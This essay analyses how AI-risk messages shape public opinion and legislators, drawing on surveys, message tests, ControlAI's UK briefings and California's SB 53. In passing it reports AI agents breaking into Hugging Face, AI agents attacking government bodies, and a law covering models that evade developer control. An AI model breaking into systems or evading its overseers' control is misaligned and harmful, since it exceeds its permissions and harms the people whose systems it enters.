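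The effective altruism movement can hardly be both the industry's enemy and its servant, although some members might be one and some the other. A former Biden official told POLITICO, in a remark Transformer repeats, that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Singh finds that people everywhere else mostly ask, "Who are you guys?" If that is right, most voters have never heard of the movement, and its reputation is mainly a problem with officials, journalists and activists.

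Members of the effective altruism movement complain that the public sees only part of it. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many effective altruists, including some in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. She cites an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in the movement, that it has saved about 340,000 lives. She also says much of the movement is staying quiet during the attacks, which leaves its critics and its most alarming members to describe it.

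### Did the attacks work?

The attacks did not stop the public from worrying about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. But Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company leaders' warnings were in the news at the same time, so the rise might have been larger without the attacks. The attacks may also have worked only on Republicans. The gap between the parties in YouGov's September poll fits that explanation, but it could be older than the attacks.

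garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that a popular cause doesn't suffer when an unpopular person supports it. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users shared his post with comments such as "Bernie sucks, but this is based". That is an anecdote about a policy those users already liked. People don't need to trust Sanders to dislike a camera on their street, whereas most of them would have to trust somebody before believing that a future AI system could kill them. The field's image probably matters less when it asks for safety rules than when it predicts extinction.

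The November midterm results are consistent with this distinction but don't prove it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) treats AI populists as a separate faction from the AI safety community, and reports that the populists' political groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Hostility to the industry doesn't depend on the safety community's reputation. It is less clear whether the safety community would have done as well campaigning on extinction under its own name.

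### Do people trust AI scientists?

The best survey evidence on trust comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked national probability samples of US adults, including 1,716 people in February 2025, the same 13 questions about different kinds of scientists. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favorable.

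| Question | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Don't feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Don't create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Respondents thought AI scientists were fairly competent but trusted them much less than they trusted other scientists. They were more worried about AI scientists' values and the possible effects of their work. Perceived arrogance doesn't explain the difference, because respondents rated AI scientists almost the same as scientists in general on whether they feel superior.

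AI scientists had one advantage, which was that views of them were less politically divided. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, also found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that the parties differed on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. A scientist who warns about AI might therefore meet distrust that has little to do with AI. Both surveys came before the attacks of September 2026, so the gap over AI scientists may have widened since.

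Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists, not safety researchers, and most respondents were probably thinking of people who build AI. The scientists' low scores could even help someone who warns about AI. People who already think AI scientists cause unintended consequences are more likely to agree with the warning, unless it comes from an AI scientist.

Testing whether the messenger matters requires giving people the same warning from different speakers, and such experiments on AI risk are hard to find. Participants in Field's study found Russell's text the most convincing of four by different writers, but the arguments also differed. *Public perception of scientists* (2023) notes that earlier research had shown little about which characteristics cause people to trust scientists in general.

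Climate research offers some indirect evidence. In online experiments that Attari, Krantz and Weber published in 2016, people read about a researcher who advised them to use less energy. Participants found the researcher less credible, and were less willing to follow the advice, if the researcher's own carbon footprint was large. Listeners may react the same way to someone who says AI could kill everyone while working at an AI company.

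Quitting would remove that objection, but the changes in AI over the previous two years probably do more to explain why the post announcing Coxon's resignation spread so widely. Jan Leike had also quit, and his similar post in 2024 reached far fewer people.

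## Which messages change what the public thinks

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead their warnings about AI with jobs and children, partly because extinction came last in one test. MIRI's supporters can point to other studies, in which people who heard about extinction became more worried about it. Neither result refutes the other, because the studies measured different things.

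### A contest between 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They had written 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition.

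Researchers call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It stops people from giving every message a high mark. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. In this test, 1,063 people saw 60 messages each, or 63,780 in total, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. Suppose people picked one of them as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times. Its score would be:

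(1,100 − 700) / 3,540 = +0.11

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores average about zero. A negative score means that a message did worse than average, not that it failed to persuade anyone. Even if all 18 had been excellent, some would have scored below zero.

Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and extinction did poorly, with extinction last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction came last "across all demographics", but in the text it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among 18 to 24-year-olds.

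With three messages per theme, a single bad one can pull down the average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better extinction message might also have scored higher, although the researchers concluded that theme mattered more than wording.

The result for weapons doesn't fit well with the study's theory that people avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, yet they did better than messages about two everyday harms. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Extinction messages may have done poorly because readers couldn't picture how AI would kill anyone, whereas people already know what weapons of mass destruction do.

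Even the winning theme, jobs, is a poor basis for a campaign that needs people to call their representatives. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People can pick a message that didn't change their views. A bus driver who already expects a self-driving bus to replace him may pick the jobs message because he agrees with it, even though it tells him nothing new. An extinction message might double his estimate of the danger and still not be the one he picks. The test had no control group and didn't measure anyone's views before and after they saw the messages. Since Seismic campaigns on AI risk, it would also be good for someone else to repeat the test.

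### Can people tell what persuaded them?

Asking people whether a message changed their minds may not show its real effect, because someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. This concern applies to a pilot by Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

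In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an October 2025 experiment in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI. Half, chosen at random, saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern. The others also read a longer description with examples, and the one for superintelligence finished by mentioning the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

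The experiment was small, so the true increase could be twice as large. Both groups also learned what each concern was, so the experiment shows that extra detail adds little but doesn't measure the effect of a first warning.

In the ranking, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. None of these was among the six themes in Seismic's contest, so the contest may have missed a more effective theme. Jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, ahead of relationships with AI, though people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence on average.

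### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the university's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event.

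The researchers asked attendees twice how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both answers for 89 of them. Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

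Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Heard about AI existential risk before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The overall rise is unlikely to be chance. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the 29 rises and six falls with what we would expect if rises and falls were equally likely. But the ratio doesn't show why people changed their views. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, and an hour spent thinking about any disaster might make it seem more likely. A control group could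 have helped separate these explanations.

The audience was also very unusual. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, though the paper discloses this and most of its other weaknesses. At most, the study shows that a blunt warning of extinction need not put off people who were curious enough to attend.

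### The media studies of 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks, had already used the same before-and-after design online. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The increase was close to the one at Harvard, but it started from a much lower estimate.

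In the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 follow-up, which showed each of seven media items to 50 Americans, the most effective message depended on the question. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a shutdown raised estimates most, by 11 points, while a milder TIME article co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised them by about four. But when the same participants rated how concerned they felt, both TIME articles produced a rise of 1.3 points out of 10, and items from The Economist and CNN raised concern slightly more.

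The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. That is plausible, but the articles also differed in content and length, groups of 50 are too small to rank seven items reliably, and these studies had no control group.

### Fear and hope

For an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or no article. One article focused on the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

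The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk "extremely low", and it raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The result for regulation was less clear. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so this result doesn't justify telling campaigners that hope works better than fear. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. Johanna thinks the hopeful article made up for arousing less fear because readers found it more credible and were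 more convinced that regulation would work.

Each tone had only one article, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the advice to pair a frightening claim with a solution that sounds workable is sensible, and neither the 2023 extinction statement nor Coxon's resignation post included one.

A larger randomized experiment tested warnings about everyday harms instead. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read either a definition of AI or the definition followed by a mock news article. One article warned about jobs, medical errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. On seven-point scales, it made people 0.80 points more negative about AI's expected effect on daily life and lowered support for developing AI by 0.67. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21.

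That gap matters to campaigners because making people dislike AI was much easier than making them want rules for it. The article also made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, an unwelcome side effect for a field whose main messengers are scientists. The researchers removed people who rushed through the articles but had no equivalent way to remove impatient people from the control group, which weakens the comparison.

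Short messages seem to change opinion less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), some participants read one sentence about AI's dangers, including the end of humanity. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read the sentence. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

Optimistic messages about AI can also change opinion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. In the May 2024 experiment, an optimistic article about daily life did not reduce support. Tests in which people hear only one side therefore probably overstate how well a campaign will do against a well-funded opponent.

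### Arguments, victims and incidents

Warnings about extinction don't always raise people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), and estimated it again. According to the LessWrong version, participants in the first survey were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them.

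The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often tell the public how many scientists are worried. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because change comes too fast or people acquire tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents did less well. But only about 45 of the 500 people in the main survey read each argument, and participants rated even the control about as compelling as the rest.

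Describing a victim can make a distant danger easier to imagine. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward and reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Some stories followed one person, while others gave statistics about many. All of them raised concern, but those about one person raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

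The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one that described an imagined future event instead of drawing on a news report. So a story about a catastrophic risk can be more compelling than one about an everyday risk if it focuses on one person. This makes Seismic's contest harder to interpret, because its messages about jobs and children may have won by being more vivid. A story about one family during an AI takeover might have done better than a general statement about humanity.

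By the summer of 2026, campaigners also had a real incident to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August, separated by sex and political leaning. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The script in these groups covered present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then catastrophic risks, then regulation.

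In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

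That fits the AI Impacts experiment, in which expert opinion performed poorly. However, Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The story may also have become less persuasive since August, as more people have heard it.

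Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, incident reports and a way to turn AI off in a crisis. A campaign for such rules may not need to convince anyone about extinction, but a campaign for a pause probably does, since fear drove support for a pause in the Oxford experiment. Seismic and MIRI may disagree about messages partly because they are asking for different things.

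Some messages about everyday harms could make extinction from AI harder to believe. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI, all focused on finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two best definitions made people less likely to describe AI as sentient or conscious. That helps explain biased algorithms, which was the institute's aim, but someone who thinks of AI as a pattern-finder may struggle to imagine it resisting shutdown. The pilot did not test for this effect, and campaigners who want to discuss both everyday harms and extinction should test for it.

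### Messages that win votes

Political groups usually test whether a message helps a candidate. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos. The firm, which works for Democrats, found that videos mixing AI with economic populism raised support for the party more than videos on other topics.

Its example script says AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises people a new job, free health care and secure housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Voters may simply have liked the promises. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. The objection is fair, and it applies to message testing in general, which favors whatever moves people, whether or not it is true. A campaign might find that "AI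 will kill everyone by 2028" tests better than "AI could kill everyone", but it would have to explain the claim if the prediction failed.

Candidates' positions on AI can also affect whether voters support them. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against limits on state AI laws. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support a candidate who would make AI companies liable for harming children. No candidate in the experiment took a position on extinction, and Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people say would change their vote.

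In another of their questions, 70% wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. People were about as willing to punish the unfamiliar harm when asked to suppose it had happened. This suggests that many people doubt such catastrophes will happen, but would care if they believed in them. It also fits how the focus groups reacted to Hugging Face.

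### Why the results can all be right

The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message would make people act | Other messages | Jobs first, extinction last |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Same people earlier | Extinction talk: +6.4 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | Estimated chance of extinction | Same people earlier | Extinction media: +6.8 points |
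| Johanna | Perceived risk, support for policies | People who read nothing | Fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause most |
| Hoes and Gilardi | How capable AI is of catastrophe | People who read nothing | Extinction headlines raised it |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script | An earlier script | A real incident beat executives' warnings |
| Blue Rose Research | Support for Democrats | Other videos | AI populism did best |

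Most of these studies measured concern or support, two of the outcomes used to judge campaigns. Seismic asked about action, but only about what people thought they would do. None measured salience, which the polls suggest is what the public debate about AI most lacks.

The message that raises concern the most may not be the one people say would move them to act. Suppose, as an invented example, that a message about extinction raises the share of people who are very concerned about AI from 38% to 45%, while a message about children raises it to 42%. Most people nevertheless say the children message would be more likely to make them sign a petition. A campaign that wants signatures this week should use the children message, but one that wants voters to accept a costly treaty might reasonably choose the extinction message.

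### How long does the effect last?

None of these studies reports a follow-up with the same people weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory noted that about half of such effects tended to persist in earlier research. Nobody has checked whether that holds for the Harvard talk, but if it did, about three of the 6.4 points would remain.

The Harvard survey gives an indirect clue about whether hearing the arguments permanently raises people's estimates. If it did, those who had already heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, but all the groups began with similar estimates. The data can't show whether the effect of earlier warnings had faded, people had since heard good counterarguments, or newcomers who attend such a talk are unusually worried to begin with.

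News coverage may change public opinion in ways a single article can't. The Observatory asked participants to name three possible causes of human extinction before showing them any material. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022, and about 12% did in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. The two groups were made up of different people, and only the first included Dutch participants, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

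Everyday-harm messages might also last longer because daily life reminds people of them. A parent who has read about companion chatbots will remember the warning whenever their daughter picks up her phone. Almost nothing in an ordinary week reminds people that a future system might escape control. But people may remember a claim as shocking as extinction without reminders.

Even a lasting change in opinion might not lead to action. In recent experiments with persuasive chatbots, researchers found no sign that the conversations which changed attitudes most also produced the most petition signatures or donations. If the same is true of AI warnings, campaigners can't use a rise in concern to estimate how many more people will sign a petition.

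### An experiment that could decide

Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments came closest to the right comparison, but they measured only how people rated the risks. To choose between MIRI's approach and Seismic's, researchers would need to follow people for longer and measure what they do. They could randomly assign adults to four texts of equal length:

- An unrelated text, for comparison.
- An extinction message.
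- An everyday-harm message about jobs or children.
- A message that begins with an everyday harm and leads to extinction, as in the Engagious script.

MIRI and Seismic should each write ten versions of their message, so that neither could blame the result on poor wording, and both should check the combined message. Every warning would end with the same request. Participants would then explain the danger in their own words, rate their concern and rank AI against other issues. They would also say whether they support two different kinds of law, such as age limits for companion chatbots and a government power to halt the training of a dangerous model, and they could send a real message to their representative. The researchers would ask most of these questions again after one month and three months.

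The study would need a large sample because few participants will write to a politician. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share who do, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or just over 15,000 in total. Even if half of them dropped out by the third month, enough would remain to detect a rise from 35% to 40% in the share who count AI among their most important voting issues.

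MIRI's approach would look better if the extinction message raised salience and action at least as much as the other messages, and if the effect lasted three months. Seismic's would look better if the everyday-harm message did the same and also raised support for the power to halt training. If the everyday-harm message raised support only for age limits, Leicht would be right that a popular campaign can drift away from catastrophic risk. If the combined message worked best, both groups would have to change their advice. If all differences between the messages disappeared by the third month, the choice of theme would matter much less than having the money to keep repeating the message.

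The experiment wouldn't show what happens when millions of people hear the same warning and talk about it, or whether a respected scientist speaking out would encourage others to do the same. But at a few dollars per completed survey, it might cost between $100,000 and $200,000, a small fraction of what MIRI alone planned to spend on outreach in 2026.

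## What moves legislators and governments

Persuading more people to write to their representatives only helps if the representatives respond. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning officials different messages and comparing their responses. These experiments show cause and effect, but usually for small responses, such as clicking on a link. Researchers can also trace a law or a speech back to the people who asked for it. This approach covers the outcomes campaigners care about, but for AI, the campaigners wrote much of the history themselves.

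### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff of Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. Their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), compared three kinds of email: one told a story about AI, one offered expert information with a fact sheet, and one only described the think tank. Each kind had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics, and each office received one of the six emails at random. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

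The researchers measured engagement by counting the offices that clicked a link to learn more, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the plain description of the think tank. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, whatever their party.

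These are relative increases, which can sound bigger than they are. If 10% of offices had responded to the plain email, a 34% increase would mean that 13.4% responded to the story.

In a later article for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the Schiffs called stories at least as "persuasive" as expert information. That goes too far, because the experiment measured attention, probably including that of assistants who open the mail. A legislator can click on the story of Williams's arrest and still decide that the police should keep facial recognition. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and the Schiffs' examples, rivalry with China and a wrongful arrest, are much easier to believe than extinction.

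Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did those in states with little experience of AI policy. The Schiffs point out that this creates a difficulty for advocates, because some state legislatures meet for only a month a year and the ones that most need outside information may be the least able to take it in.

### Can a briefing change a legislator's position?

The most relevant experiment on this question was not about AI. Adam Zelizer ran it while working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. He describes it in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random, so he could compare legislators who had heard about a bill with colleagues who had not. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer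 concludes that staff briefings, group discussions and cues from colleagues all help legislators take positions.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to brief officials about AI, but only about 19 legislators heard about each bill. Zelizer also came from a caucus inside the legislature, whereas AI campaigners are usually outsiders promoting a cause.

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could also undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies, on which many legislators presumably already had opinions. *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of research by Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg, reports that statistics and public opinion interested politicians most, ahead of news stories and what rival parties were doing. An advocate with one page might therefore tell one story to get attention, but should add a statistic and a poll result.

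### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has run the largest documented effort to brief legislators on extinction risk. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings with British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. Roughly a third were members of Parliament (MPs), a third were from the House of Lords, and a third from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, although people had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

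She found that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staff, mostly busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Emails to strangers worked better than she expected, and nobody minded repeated reminders.

García Martínez avoids opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because an MP would ask how, and she lacks the authority to convince them herself. Instead, she shows them the 2023 extinction statement and lets them read the signatories' names. This seems to work better on MPs than on the public, since the argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts experiment. MPs may care more about credentials because they have to justify their positions. But she had no comparison group, so the 45 minutes of conversation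 that followed may have mattered more than the names.

The statement that lawmakers sign is also more cautiously worded than ControlAI's home page. The *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation. It mentions extinction only by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called preventing it a priority. An MP can therefore sign without personally predicting extinction. That was probably good drafting, but the number of signatures overstates how many lawmakers share ControlAI's fears.

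lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. About three staff had worked on it for 16 months and held more than 160 meetings. Of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% later signed. The higher rate could reflect a better pitch, more alarming news or a different way of counting.

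The authors disclose that their group collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. They compare the campaign with eight others and place its speed "at or near the top". That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. The table compares the campaigns on MPs alone, using the authors' figures.

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
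|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. But hardly any MPs had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started, whereas the others campaigned on familiar subjects. Friends of the Earth also asked less of its 412 MPs, who only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion.

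ControlAI makes similar claims about other countries. Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Witnesses included two people from ControlAI, MIRI's chief executive and the leaders of the Future of Life Institute. Hearings are a form of policy uptake, but with these witnesses the committee heard largely from one side of the debate.

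ControlAI could get much better evidence with little extra work. It could list every MP it has not yet met, randomly choose half to approach first, and count how often each half mentions superintelligence in Parliament over the next six months. A researcher with no ties to the campaign could do the counting, because Parliament publishes a searchable record of everything MPs say there.

### From the briefings to the prime minister

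On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His statement closely resembles what ControlAI had been telling MPs for two years. The table lists the steps between ControlAI's message and his statement, and the evidence that ControlAI influenced each one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Evidence of ControlAI's influence |
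|---|---|---|
| March | MPs propose emergency powers to shut down AI systems | Direct: it helped draft the proposal |
| 8 September | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduces a bill to ban superintelligence | Direct: it drew up the bill |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to back the bill and seek a treaty | Good: it published their letter |
| Early autumn | Burnham promises to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 | Timing only |
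| 30 November | Burnham calls for human control of AI | Timing only |

The March proposal was an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it alongside Sobel. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI clearly influenced this text before Parliament, although amendments are much easier to propose than to pass.

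The same is true of Sobel's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* reports that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service were among those who signed the letter supporting Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

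The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to pursue an international agreement. Within weeks he told his party conference that he would use the presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI. If the letter influenced Burnham himself, it was most likely here. But a prime minister who wanted to say something about AI would have thought of the G20 without the letter. Showing influence would require a plan for the presidency from before 11 September that left AI out, or an official who remembers the letter changing the plan.

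*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes other pressures that autumn. Jacob Coxon's resignation had made superintelligence widely known, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Parliament's human rights committee had separately called for a new AI law and a regulator (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Even so, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, though a lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement.

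In late November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He also spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) traces his warning to conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, the government's team for testing AI models, and doesn't mention ControlAI.

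In its letter to Burnham, the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Burnham's remarks fit these findings better than they fit ControlAI's campaign. He talked about AI improving itself and called for incident reports and independent checks. The announcement includes neither the word "extinction" nor a ban on superintelligence.

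ControlAI says, correctly, that it has briefed the prime minister's office. But the briefing had taken place by early May, before Burnham took office, so it must have been for his predecessor's staff and proves little about ControlAI's influence on Burnham. The campaign may still have helped indirectly, because a prime minister who knows that more than 70 lawmakers want a ban takes less of a risk by proposing something milder.

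The AI safety community may have had more influence through Britain's AI Safety Institute than through any recent campaign. The government was paying attention to warnings about extreme risks when it created the institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Three years later, the institute was able to brief a prime minister from a different party within days of an attack. If this account is right, the main effect of the early warnings was the creation of a body that officials now believe.

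### What California kept and what it cut

Advocates got an AI law in California in 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, whose earlier AI bill, SB 1047, had been vetoed, introduced SB 53 that year, and Governor Newsom signed it in September. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Its report, published in June 2025, recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Wiener then amended his bill, SB 53, to follow the report and said publicly that he was doing so. His statement and the matching changes to the bill are much better evidence of influence than anything connecting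 ControlAI to Burnham.

Supporters argued for the bill on grounds of transparency and public trust, and promised that it would not hold back innovation. The law refers to "catastrophic risk" rather than extinction. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. So the law covers an early version of MIRI's central worry, in words that a skeptic about superintelligence could accept.

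SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But it leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while industry groups opposed it.

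Leicht could claim this as a success, since these are almost exactly the first steps he recommends. Soares could reply that it took a stronger bill to get there, because without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and no report. Both are probably right, but the case doesn't show that a blunter bill would have done more, since Newsom rejected even SB 1047, which Soares considered too mild.

### Who decides when voters aren't watching

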